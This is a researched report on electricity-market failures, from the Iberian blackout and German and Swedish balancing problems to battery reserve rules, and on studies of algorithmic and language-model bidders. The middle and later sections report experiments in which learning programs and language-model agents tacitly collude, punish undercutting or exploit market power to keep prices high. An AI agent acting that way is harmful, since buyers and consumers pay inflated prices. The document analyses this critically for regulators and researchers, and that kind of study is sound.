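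At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces within the next two seconds. Each disconnection further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Rooftop panels also switched off. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

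The grid lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in the 78 seconds before Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. This loss was smaller than the 3,000 MW reference incident. Reserves that supply real power could not stop the cascade, because the grid was short of equipment to absorb reactive power. The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but did not help either. Their designers had mainly prepared for a falling frequency, which the plans counter by cutting off customers. Cutting off customers further reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

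Some of the plants broke the rules that applied to them, and some of the rules were inadequate. The table separates the two.

| Factor | Did the plants or operators follow the rules? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power factor at solar and wind plants | Yes. Spanish rules prescribed it | Plants absorbed less reactive power when their output fell |
| Overvoltage protection | Not always. Many settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs | Some plants disconnected too early |
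| Reactive power from conventional plants | Some fell short of a rule requiring them to follow a reference value at least 75% of the time | Less voltage support than the operator was counting on |
| Speed of conventional plants' response | No rule specified it | Weak support when the voltage changed quickly |
| Voltage limit on the 400 kV network | Yes. Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV | Little or no margin before disconnection |
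| Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power | Yes. Operators switched them by hand | Only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32 |

Breaches of the rules therefore explain part of the cascade, but it's hard to say how large a part. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections. pv magazine instead describes uncertainty about "some" of them, which it attributes to gaps in the data. ENTSO-E also notes that some conventional plants may have been exempt from the 75% rule.

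The fixed power factor and the narrow voltage margin would have remained even with perfect compliance. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe.

The US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) notes that Spain had for many years required most renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage, but had not used the capability. The grid operator planned to start using it in late 2025. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), adds that the operator had identified the gap and was waiting for its regulator to approve new rules.

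The fixed power factor is the part of this case most relevant to per-agent limits. Any solar plant would have passed a check of its ratio of reactive to real power, yet it would still have pushed the voltage up whenever its output fell. The panel attributes these effects to fixed settings and manual switching, not to learning. Markets also contributed, because changes in trading schedules can make many plants change their output quickly at the same time.

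### Germany's shortages in June 2019

On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, Germany needed more balancing power than its grid operators held in reserve. The operators bought extra power on the exchange and relied heavily on support from neighbouring countries. Yet the country had enough capacity. On 25 June, the market still had 7,000 MW of unused plants and flexible demand, according to *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*, a German parliamentary paper.

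The grid operators published a first analysis in July, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019). On the first two days, a fast-moving storm front had caused errors in forecasts of wind and, to a lesser extent, solar power. On 12 June the main exchange also closed for an hour of maintenance, which made it harder for traders to correct their positions. On 25 June there were no large forecast errors, so the operators suspected the traders.

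The traders had a strong incentive to be short, meaning to deliver less energy than they had sold. Prices for quarter-hour blocks of power reached €1,300 per MWh on the exchange, while hourly prices stayed moderate. The imbalance price, which firms pay for energy they fail to deliver, was linked only to the hourly prices. If the imbalance price was €300, a firm that sold 1 MWh for €1,300 and delivered nothing would gain €1,000. A firm that was short because of a forecast error would also have no financial reason to buy the missing energy for €1,300 when it could pay the grid operator €300.

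A surcharge was supposed to prevent this by multiplying the imbalance price by 1.5, adding at least €100 per MWh, once operators had activated 80% of their automatic and manual reserves. But the 80% calculation left out help from abroad and the operators' own purchases on the exchange. In a severe shortage, the emergency measures that kept the grid running could therefore delay the surcharge. Some of the sellers on the exchange may have been short themselves, and the operators asked for an investigation into whether the power they had bought there was ever delivered.

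Germany's energy regulator later found that five firms, including Statkraft and Centrica, had broken the rules by failing to keep their portfolios balanced (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020). The finding amounted to a warning. The regulator criticised firms for entering energy they did not have in their generation forecasts, and for managing their positions according to the national balance without considering what their own plants were producing.

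In 2021 the regulator went further and fined Energi Danmark €200,000 and Optimax Energy €175,000 for market manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) describes eight situations involving Energi Danmark and seven involving Optimax Energy in which the firms, shortly before delivery, offered power that they neither had nor intended to obtain. The firms could still appeal the fines at the time.

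June 2019 is therefore weak evidence that rule-abiding traders can cause a shortfall. The duty to keep a portfolio balanced is a per-agent constraint, since an inspector can check it from one firm's records. On 25 June, the shortfall seems to have come largely from firms that ignored this duty. The first two days are more ambiguous, because bad forecasts would have left some firms short even if they had all obeyed the rules.

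The case also shows that a per-agent constraint achieves little when breaking it pays immediately and checking it takes months. The regulator went through more than 100 million pieces of trading and portfolio data before issuing its fines. It did not specify whether people or software had placed the offers, so its findings don't show whether any agent learned, but people and software would have had the same incentive.

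Grid operators quickly moved an increase in their reserves forward to 29 June and added about 1,000 MW of manual reserve. In 2020 the regulator approved a new imbalance price tied mainly to quarter-hour trades, with a markup when Germany is short of power. Bundesnetzagentur's *New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price* (2020) presents the new price as a way to remove the wrong incentives.

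### Reserves that run out of charge

A battery can stay within its power rating and still fail to deliver a reserve, because a rating in megawatts doesn't show how long the battery can sustain that output. Suppose 300 batteries, each able to deliver 10 MW and store 10 MWh, sell 3,000 MW of reserve for a whole evening. If a large power plant fails and the operator calls on all of them at full power, they run out after an hour. The operator then loses 3,000 MW at once, just as it would if a shared setting had disconnected them.

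State-of-charge rules are meant to prevent this by requiring a battery to hold enough energy for the reserve it has sold. If the rule requires enough for two hours at full delivery, each of these batteries can sell only 5 MW. But the owner then can't sell the stored energy elsewhere, even when the price is high and the grid could use it.

Texas and California, the two US states with the most batteries, have both had disputes about how much charge batteries must hold. In 2023, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, proposed checking each battery's charge against the reserves it had sold. Battery companies objected that the proposal treated them more harshly than other plants and would keep useful energy idle. California's operator adopted a temporary rule that let it require a minimum charge on days when supply looked tight. It later moved towards instructing particular batteries to hold their charge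 and compensating the owners for missed sales.

The Texan check is a per-agent constraint because it applies to one battery at a time. It is a better constraint than a power rating because it reflects what the operator needs the battery to do. The battery's software makes little difference to the problem, since the battery would run out after the same hour whether it was controlled by a fixed rule, an optimiser or a learning program.

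### Swedish imbalance prices

Sweden's recent price spikes followed a change in how the market works rather than a physical failure. Until 4 March 2025, Nordic operators activated manual reserve by hand in hourly periods. They then switched to an automated market that selects bids every 15 minutes. Sweden's imbalance price comes from this market, so the change directly affected balance responsible parties. Tolstrup and colleagues compared prices, in euros per MWh, before and after the switch.

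| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 23.58 | 30.28 |
| Standard deviation | 54.00 | 147.39 |
| Lowest | −1,005 | −10,000 |
| Highest | 1,203 | 5,500 |

At the lowest price, a firm that delivered 1 MWh more than scheduled had to pay €10,000 for it.

The average rose by 28%, while the standard deviation, which measures how widely prices vary, almost tripled. But a few extreme prices can raise the standard deviation a lot. Over nine months in one price area, about five quarter-hours at −€10,000 would be enough to raise it from 54 to 147. The figures therefore show that extreme prices became possible, but not that ordinary quarter-hours became three times as volatile.

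One explanation is that few suppliers in southern Sweden offer manual reserve. Suppose they offer 60 MW at about €100 and their next bid is €5,000. As long as the lines from other areas have room, cheaper bids from those areas can cover any further need. When the lines are full, a need for 61 MW instead of 60 raises the price from about €100 to €5,000 for everyone who is short in southern Sweden.

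Tolstrup and colleagues give three other reasons. The automated market activates bids much more often than before, so it sets the imbalance price in more periods. Operators also correct imbalances area by area, so the south has to solve more of its problems locally. Finally, firms needed time to adapt their forecasts and trading to 15-minute periods, and this part of the volatility has eased. But Sweden had already introduced 15-minute settlement in May 2023, so it alone can't explain a sudden change in March 2025.

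Herding of the Dutch kind is a less likely cause, because Swedish firms do not see imbalance prices during the delivery hour, and trading within a price area closes an hour before delivery starts. The early close also makes the spikes harder to avoid, since a firm that discovers an error in the last hour before delivery can no longer trade to correct it.

The prices alone are not enough to establish whether any bidder withheld supply, but if the lines are full and the operator needs every local bid, the owner of the last one can ask for almost any price up to the cap. The automated part was the operators' selection of bids, and neither the prices nor the reform is evidence of whether the software behind the bids learned.

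The national grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, has responded by consulting on a lower price cap. This would limit how much a firm could lose in one quarter-hour, but it would not add reserve in the south, and it could discourage suppliers whose costs really are high.

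## Do learning bidders raise prices without being told to collude?

A plant in an ordinary energy auction can be as hard to replace as the last supplier of reserve in southern Sweden. Suppose two 60 MW plants, A and B, each cost €20 per MWh to run, demand is 100 MW and the market caps bids at €4,000 per MWh. If both plants bid €20, they just cover their running costs. But Plant B can supply only 60 MW, so Plant A can bid €4,000 and still sell the other 40 MW.

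Both plants then receive €4,000 per MWh, 200 times their cost. Buyers pay €400,000 for an hour of power that would have cost them €2,000. Every bid is legal, and neither plant exceeds its rating.

Plant A has market power because the grid can't meet demand without it. It earns €159,200 above its running cost without coordinating with Plant B. As long as B bids less than about €2,670, the cap is A's most profitable bid, even if the auction takes place only once. B earns more, €238,800, because it sells its full 60 MW at the same price. A third plant of the same size would end A's market power, since any two plants could then meet the demand.

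### How tacit collusion differs

Now suppose demand falls to 50 MW, which either plant could meet alone. If both bid €4,000 and share the sales equally, each earns €99,500 an hour. A plant that bid €3,999 instead would sell all 50 MW and earn €198,950. In a single auction, the plants would therefore undercut each other until the price was close to €20.

If the auction repeats every hour, the high price can last. Suppose Plant B responds to any undercutting by bidding €20 for the next two hours. If A undercuts, it earns €198,950 in the first hour and nothing in the next two. If it keeps its bid at €4,000, it earns €298,500 over the same three hours.

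This is tacit collusion, because the threat of punishment keeps the price high without any agreement between the plants. Unlike market power, it requires memory, because B's bid depends on what A did earlier, and foresight, because A gives up profit now to earn more later.

Market power and tacit collusion also need different remedies, because tacit collusion can occur even when no plant is indispensable. New plants and transmission lines reduce market power, and limits on the bids of indispensable plants can too. *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (2025) examines one example of such limits, the automatic checks in New England and New York.

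### From consumer prices to batteries

Much of the concern about learning algorithms goes back to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as the latest prices of all firms, and a column for each price it could charge. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates one entry:

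new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, an estimate of 100 rises to 103.5 if the firm earns 40 and the highest estimate in the next situation is 100. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a price at random to explore.

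The firms learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. When one firm undercut, the other lowered its own price, then gradually raised it again. Nobody had programmed this response, and the firms could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so it would be hard to apply to such behaviour. The effect weakened with more firms but was still substantial with three or four. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

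Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few battery operators that learned separately when to buy and sell electricity, using only past prices and their own profits. The operators quickly reached decisions that Abada and Lambin call "seemingly collusive", because the cause might have been poor exploration rather than a strategy. Abada and Lambin also find that a regulator could improve the outcome by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening while the operators learn.

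### Four learning generators

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) provides the most direct test on a simulated grid. The grid has seven connection points and four generators with capacities between 35 and 42 MW. It is adapted from an earlier study's small market, which was designed to allow strong collusion. The test can therefore show that collusion is possible, but not how common it would be.

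Seredyński and Tsaousoglou created 18 market settings by varying three features:

| Feature | Variants |
|---|---|
| Line limits | On or off |
| Total demand | 66, 85 or 96 MW |
| Running costs per MWh | All €20, from €10 to €30, or from €1 to €40 |

In each round, a generator divides its capacity into 12 equal blocks and chooses only the slope of its bids. A generator with a running cost of €20 and a slope of 120 bids €25 for its first block and €135 for its last. The slope can be anything from 0 to 4,000, matching the €4,000 price cap. The operator accepts the cheapest combination of bids that the lines can carry and sets a price at each connection point. Each generator then sees its own sales and profit and all the prices, but not its rivals' bids.

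The generators learned with TD3, a method that trains two kinds of neural network. An actor chooses the slope from the generator's recent history, and a critic estimates the long-run profit from that choice. Training lasted 100,000 market rounds in each setting. Bids were random for the first 4,000 rounds, and the random variation then shrank to zero. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou measured the outcome over the last 10,000 rounds.

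During training, the critics could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share. The actors bid separately and never communicated, but critics that used more than one generator's data may have helped them coordinate. Abada and Lambin's finding about decentralised learning gives some reason to suspect this. The set-up would be more realistic if one supplier trained the software for several plants. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) provides field evidence from Australia related to that situation.

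Demand, costs and lines also stayed the same throughout each run, so a price could fall only if someone changed their bid. On a real grid, a price might also fall because the wind picked up, which would make it harder for a generator to detect undercutting. This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, since Calvano and colleagues still found collusion in their simpler market when conditions varied randomly.

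With the line limits off, prices were generally only modestly above the level that honest bids would have produced. This may be because no single generator is indispensable, since any three can supply at least 115 MW and demand never exceeds 96 MW. With the limits on, markups were much larger, and they rose with demand and with the similarity of the generators' costs. When a line is full, a cheap plant behind it cannot replace power from an expensive plant on the other side.

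### Three tests for collusion

High prices alone could not show whether the generators were colluding, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou studied three settings more closely, all with line limits. They looked for settings where bidding was fairly stable, not every generator was bidding the maximum, and at least one generator could have gained in the short run by changing its bid.

To test for punishment, they forced one generator to make the bid that would be most profitable in the current round if its rivals repeated their latest bids. In a collusive market, the rivals should bid lower for a while, reducing that generator's profit, and then return to their old bids.

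In the test of memory and foresight, the generators trained again with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. If punishment was keeping prices high, this change should lower them.

The best-response test starts from the learned bids and repeatedly lets each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid. Under collusion, the first generators to switch should gain at first, but their profits should eventually fall below their level before anyone switched.

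| Setting | Response to a forced deviation | Without memory and foresight | Repeated best responses | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, costs €1–40 | Rivals bid lower, then returned to earlier bids | No general fall in bids, but no punishment | Early gains, then generally lower profits | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Low demand, costs €10–30 | Two of three rivals responded strongly | No general fall in bids, but no punishment | Early gains, then lower profits for all | Consistent with tacit collusion |
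| Medium demand, costs €1–40 | No clear punishment, and the deviator kept its gain | Bids close to before, still no punishment | No such pattern | Market power from line limits |

In the setting with costs of €10–30, the generator that hardly responded may have been free-riding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest its two rivals could punish the deviator well enough without its help.

The memory test gives weaker support for collusion than the table suggests. The paper originally predicted that bids would become more competitive, but they did not do so consistently. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count the test in favour of collusion in the low-demand settings because the punishments disappeared. But a generator with almost no memory can hardly respond to what a rival did earlier, so the punishments were almost certain to disappear. And if bids stay high without the punishments, the punishments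 were probably not the main reason they were high.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that line limits also supported the high prices in these two settings. Their experiment is stronger evidence that learning agents find and use market power than that they collude. They call the results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

They picked the settings that looked most suspicious, so two out of three is not an estimate of how often collusion would occur. They also don't report how much the results vary between repeated training runs, whereas Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters. The settings with the largest markups were probably not among those tested. Markups were higher when demand was higher and when generators had similar costs, but the three settings have low or medium demand and unequal costs. The screening ruled out settings where all the generators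 bid the maximum, although buyers would have suffered most there.

### Market power when collusion is impossible

Learning can raise prices even when no agent can punish another. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2026) trains bidding policies for a simulated fleet of storage devices. Each policy receives only its own device's state and public conditions, such as the weather and the season. It gets no information about what rivals did, so it can't respond to undercutting. The simulated market also has no line limits.

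Brock and colleagues varied how many owners shared the fleet. With fewer owners, storage earned more and society as a whole was worse off. Brock and colleagues improved the policies by calculating, inside the simulator, how small changes would affect each owner's profit. They used this method to find an equilibrium, not to imitate how a real firm would learn.

Who owns the batteries can affect the price even when every battery stays within its rating. Suppose the price is €200 per MWh and falls by €1 for every megawatt that batteries discharge, and that the stored energy has no other use. Ten owners with 15 MW each would all discharge fully, because each earns more from the extra sales than it loses from the lower price. The price falls to €50, and together they earn €7,500 an hour. A single owner of all 150 MW would discharge only 100 MW, which keeps the price at €100 and earns €10,000 an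 hour.

Brock and colleagues note that operators have no clear test for this kind of withholding, because the value of stored energy depends on what it could earn later.

### The exploration objection

Prices can also stay high because the software never finds a better bid. For example, in the auction with 50 MW of demand, a Q-learning plant bids €3,000 early in training while its rival is experimenting with €500. It sells nothing, and its table records a low value for €3,000. Later, both plants settle at €4,000 and stop exploring. A bid of €3,000 would now raise the plant's hourly profit from €99,500 to €149,000, but the plant never tries it again.

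Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, present evidence that insufficient exploration can explain apparent collusion. Their algorithms became more competitive when they explored more thoroughly, which suggests that more sophisticated software might even lower prices. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined in detail how Q-learning works and found "no immediate reason for alarm". According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the simulated firms "never learn" the value of undercutting their rivals.

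Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept part of this criticism. They agree that algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible, and call this spurious collusion. They think the algorithms learn genuine collusion in other cases, and that the amount and type of exploration help determine which kind occurs.

Buyers pay too much whether collusion is genuine or spurious, but spurious collusion should be easier to end. A firm that installs better software would discover that undercutting is profitable, and its rivals would have to follow. In genuine collusion, rivals punish undercutting, so better software would learn to avoid it.

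Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's results are open to the same objection. In the low-demand settings, their generators didn't make profitable changes to their bids. They may have learned that such changes would end their high profits, or they may not have found them. Poor exploration doesn't so easily explain why rivals lowered their bids after a forced deviation and then raised them again. However, Lambin (2024) argues in *Less than meets the eye* that both high prices and apparent punishments can arise when agents experiment at the same time and are slow to update what they have learned. On this account, neither causes the other, and high prices can appear even among short-sighted agents without memory. That fits the memory test, in which bids stayed high after the punishments disappeared.

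*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) uses a simpler test, in which one learning generator bids against a rival that always bids its cost. The learner's most profitable bid is then known, so researchers can measure how much profit it misses. It would help to test TD3 this way on the seven-point grid. If it missed much of the possible profit, its high prices in the main experiment would be weaker evidence of collusion.

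The time that learning takes is another reason for doubt. Running 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years in a market with hourly auctions, and just under a year in one with five-minute auctions, such as Australia's. Firms could train their software in a simulator instead, but the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when the algorithms moved from their training environment to the market. The survey also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Fluence, which supplies autobidders, considers reinforcement learning impractical.

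### Markets with different algorithms

Most of these experiments give every firm the same algorithm, which may make coordination unusually easy. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that tabular Q-learning leads to high prices, while methods based on neural networks usually end close to the competitive price. Prices tended to be lower still when two of the neural methods, PPO and DQN, competed against each other, although in one set-up DQN drifted towards the monopoly price.

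*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model received written instructions to maximise profit and chose a price every round. "Patient" models were also instructed to consider long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
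| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model and one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Prices fell when the sellers used different kinds of algorithm, but not when they used larger and smaller versions of the same one. The larger version set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and they fell below the two-seller level only when there were four or more sellers.

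Language models from different companies don't reliably undercut each other either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers ran the same model, they captured 79% of the possible gain from monopoly pricing with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. On average, mixed markets were not significantly more competitive than uniform ones; only the market with one seller from each company was.

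Prices were higher in mixed markets that included Gemini than in markets where every seller was the same one of those models, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced just below it. Similarly, in the two-plant auction, Plant A raises the price but Plant B earns more.

How a firm connects a language model to the market also affects prices. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), *How language model agents reshape price competition*, sellers offered identical products and the cheapest took all the sales. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost, though some needed millions of rounds. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round. They moved towards the competitive price when they saw only summaries and updated their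 strategy every 25 rounds. When models with different set-ups competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

So a mixture of algorithms can break up collusion, but a regulator couldn't rely on it. It also wouldn't help in the two-plant auction. Sellers in these experiments have no limit on how much they can supply, whereas Plant A's high bid is profitable because Plant B's capacity is limited, and it would be just as profitable if B ran different software.

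### Language models that trade electricity

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates a local market in which ten households with solar panels sell power to ten others. Buyers can always buy from the grid at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers can always sell to it at 10, so any price in between is better for both. The market price is halfway between the lowest accepted bid and the highest accepted offer, and in theory it should settle at 15 cents.

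All 20 households used the language model gpt-5-mini. In each round, it received the household's recent bids and profits and was told to recommend a price that would maximise the household's gain over future rounds. Over 100 rounds, the market price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. The amount of power traded stayed high, so the sellers gained almost entirely at the buyers' expense. When households used a simple trial-and-error algorithm instead, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

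Lotfi and colleagues attribute the rise to buyers trying to avoid missing a trade. A buyer that bids too low pays the grid 20 cents, so it keeps bidding high, and sellers learn that they can ask for a little more.

This is not evidence of tacit collusion, because the experiment didn't test whether sellers punished undercutting, and sellers didn't need to coordinate to raise the price. If every buyer bids 18 cents and every seller asks for 14, the price is 16. A single seller that asks for 17 still makes its sale and raises the price to 17.5. A buyer could lower the price in the same way, but the language models acting for buyers apparently did so less than those acting for sellers.

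The experiment weakens the argument that learning is too slow to matter. The language models traded successfully from the first round, while the trial-and-error algorithm took about 40 rounds to do so. When Lotfi and colleagues raised both grid prices by 7 cents, only the language models adapted at once.

The sellers in this market could not talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, and found that language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Groups that mixed different models did not always collude less.

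## Do shared bidding programs weaken competition in a real market?

Most simulated bidders learn separately, but competing firms on a real grid may buy their bidding software from the same supplier. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, the economist Nicolas Eschenbaum tests whether this weakens competition among batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, using bids from April 2025 to February 2026. Fluence, one of the two largest suppliers, describes its product as an optimiser guided by learned price forecasts. Eschenbaum therefore examines whether batteries with the same software hold back power in a way that protects one another's profits, not whether the software taught itself to do so.

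### From an owner's goals to a bid

A battery's bid has ten price bands for discharging and ten for charging. The owner fixes the price of each band by 12:30 pm the day before. After that, the owner can change how many megawatts are in each band until just before each five-minute auction, but must give a reason for every change.

Suppose a 100 MW battery offers power in two price bands, $150 and $1,000 per MWh, and the market price is about $200 (prices are in Australian dollars). With all 100 MW in the lower band, the battery sells everything. If the owner moves 40 MW to the upper band, that 40 MW goes unsold.

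An autobidder makes these choices within the owner's settings, such as how much charge to keep, which contracts to honour, how much wear the warranty allows and how much risk to take. If the software forecasts a price of $400 at 7 pm, it will hold energy back at 6 pm.

Eschenbaum argues that owners rarely change the program's result because the calculation is so complex. Fluence told the Australian Energy Regulator that its customers often change it. The study does not measure how often owners do this.

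### Many owners, few suppliers

No public register lists which software each battery uses. Eschenbaum linked 42 of the study's 52 batteries to 11 software suppliers by hand, using suppliers' investor documents, owners' public statements and known bundles of hardware and software. Tesla's Autobidder runs 14 of these batteries and Fluence's Mosaic runs 10. Together, the two control about two-thirds of the 6.64 gigawatts (GW) of battery capacity whose supplier is known.

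| Region | Matched batteries | Suppliers | Largest supplier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | Fluence, 63% |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | Tesla, 59% |
| Victoria | 12 | 5 | Tesla, 57% |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | AGL's in-house software, 29% |

Battery ownership, meanwhile, is becoming less concentrated. In a submission to the federal government, Fluence (2026) estimates that at the end of 2027, when all the battery capacity financed by April 2025 is running, newcomers will control about 40% of it, and presents this as a sign of growing competition. But a newcomer that buys Autobidder or Mosaic adds an owner to the market without adding a supplier of bidding software. In Queensland and Victoria, concentration among the suppliers of batteries' bidding software is already more than twice that among battery owners.

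The suppliers' lead may not last. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* notes that new software firms can enter fairly easily and names Optigrid as a recent example.

### Publishing how much energy is stored

A battery's bids often don't show how long its charge would last. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, decided in March 2024 that firms should know more about stored energy. If batteries are running low before the evening peak, their owners have a reason to charge them, and gas plant owners have a reason to start their plants.

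The AEMC's *Enhancing reserve information final determination* (2024) also recognises the risk that firms could use up-to-date figures to predict their rivals' bids or to signal to one another. The AEMC therefore ordered that each battery's stored energy be published from July 2025, but not until the next day. It delayed near-real-time totals for each region until July 2027, when more batteries would make it harder to work out any one firm's position.

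The market operator, AEMO, chose not to wait, and its *Enhancing Reserve Information* (2024) sets out a plan to publish the regional totals from July 2025. The plan covers regions where at least three independent firms operated large batteries, which was every region except Tasmania. This condition keeps one firm's figures from its direct competitors, but three firms that all use the same supplier's software would meet it.

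After the disclosure, batteries sold at better times. Eschenbaum tested whether changes to a random sample of bids would have earned the owner more. At least one change within the energy market would have added more than $1 in 21.7% of cases before July 2025, but in only 8.8% afterwards. Better measurement may explain part of this improvement, because the study had to reconstruct each battery's charge for the earlier months.

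Batteries with the same software also behaved more alike, at least in when they changed their bids. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that two batteries' behavior was perfectly matched, and 0 means that it was unrelated.

| Pair of batteries | Timing of changes, before | Timing, after | Level of bids, before | Level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same supplier, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.371 |
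| Same supplier, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.178 |
| Different suppliers, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.271 | 0.226 |
| Different suppliers, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.217 | 0.180 |

The result for bid levels is weaker. Batteries with the same supplier in the same region bid no more alike than before, while bids from all the other pairs became less alike. The disclosure also reached every battery at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The study compares three months of autumn and early winter with eight months that include a summer, so seasonal differences could explain some of the change.

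Bids can move together without collusion. Two batteries that receive the same forecast of a $400 price at 7 pm will both save energy for it, even if each program is set up to maximise only its own customer's profit.

Shared bidding programs can raise consumers' total bill even if the average price stays the same. Suppose a region uses 1,000 MWh in a quiet hour and 3,000 MWh in a busy one, and the price is $100 per MWh in both. If synchronised bids lower the quiet-hour price to $80 and raise the busy-hour price to $120, the average of the two prices is still $100, but the total bill rises from $400,000 to $440,000.

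### Testing whose profits the bids protect

High prices don't show whether batteries are withholding power either. According to RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*, discharging batteries set prices that averaged $478 per MWh in the June quarter of 2025, nearly three times the average set by gas plants. But batteries save their energy for expensive hours, so their prices would be high even in a competitive market.

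Eschenbaum instead looks for sales that a battery did not make, even though they would have left its owner better off. Suppose the market price is $200 per MWh and battery A is selling 20 MW. Another 10 MW is offered in a higher price band and remains unsold. A's owner could earn $190 per MWh by selling that energy later. Offering the 10 MW at the market price would lower the price to $198. Over an hour, A's owner would gain $80 on the extra sales and lose $40 on the original 20 MW, for a net gain of $40. Battery B, which has a different owner but uses the same software, is selling 50 MW, so its owner would lose $100.

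An owner interested only in A's profit would make the change. The conduct parameter, λ, is the weight that A's bid appears to give to B's profit. At 0, only the owner's profit counts. At 1, a dollar lost by B counts as much as a dollar lost by the owner. Holding back the 10 MW makes sense if

40 − 100λ ≤ 0,

which requires a λ of at least 0.4.

For the real market, the study first estimates what stored energy is worth. A model works backwards from 10 pm to calculate each battery's expected earnings from keeping a megawatt-hour for later, given the time, recent prices and the charge in the region's other batteries. The study then looks at power that a battery offered just above the market price and lowers the price of some of it to the level where it would sell. It tests three shares of this power, from 10% to 50%.

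An open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch software clears the market again, with everyone else's bids unchanged. The copy is accurate enough for this purpose, with a typical error of 5 cents per MWh when run on the original bids.

Each new result shows how much the owner would have gained and how much other owners with the same software would have lost. The estimate of λ is the value that gives the smallest sum of squared unexplained gains.

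### A threshold at about 30%

The test covers 15,882 cases, each one battery in one five-minute auction between 4 pm and 10 pm. It includes 12 batteries that use Tesla's software and 7 that use Fluence's. It excludes other suppliers because they don't have enough separately owned batteries in the same region.

The results depend on the supplier's share of battery capacity near the margin, meaning capacity offered within one price band of the market price. When that share was between about 30% and 70%, λ was at least 0.75 for both suppliers and mostly 1. Below 30%, counting rivals' profits barely helped explain the bids. Above 70%, there were too few cases to test because one owner usually held most of the supplier's capacity.

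The λ estimate of 1 is less informative than it looks, because lowering a bid nearly always reduces rivals' profits. A higher λ can therefore account for more forgone profit but almost never worsens the fit, so the estimate tends towards 1 even if rivals' profits explain very little. Eschenbaum accepts that the estimate can move towards 1 when the fit barely changes, and counts it as evidence only if the fit improves materially.

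That improvement reaches no more than about 30% in the study's plots, so most of the unexplained total remains even when rivals' profits count in full. The threshold is approximate because each estimate pools auctions in which the supplier's share differs from the stated figure by up to 10 percentage points.

### Other reasons to hold back

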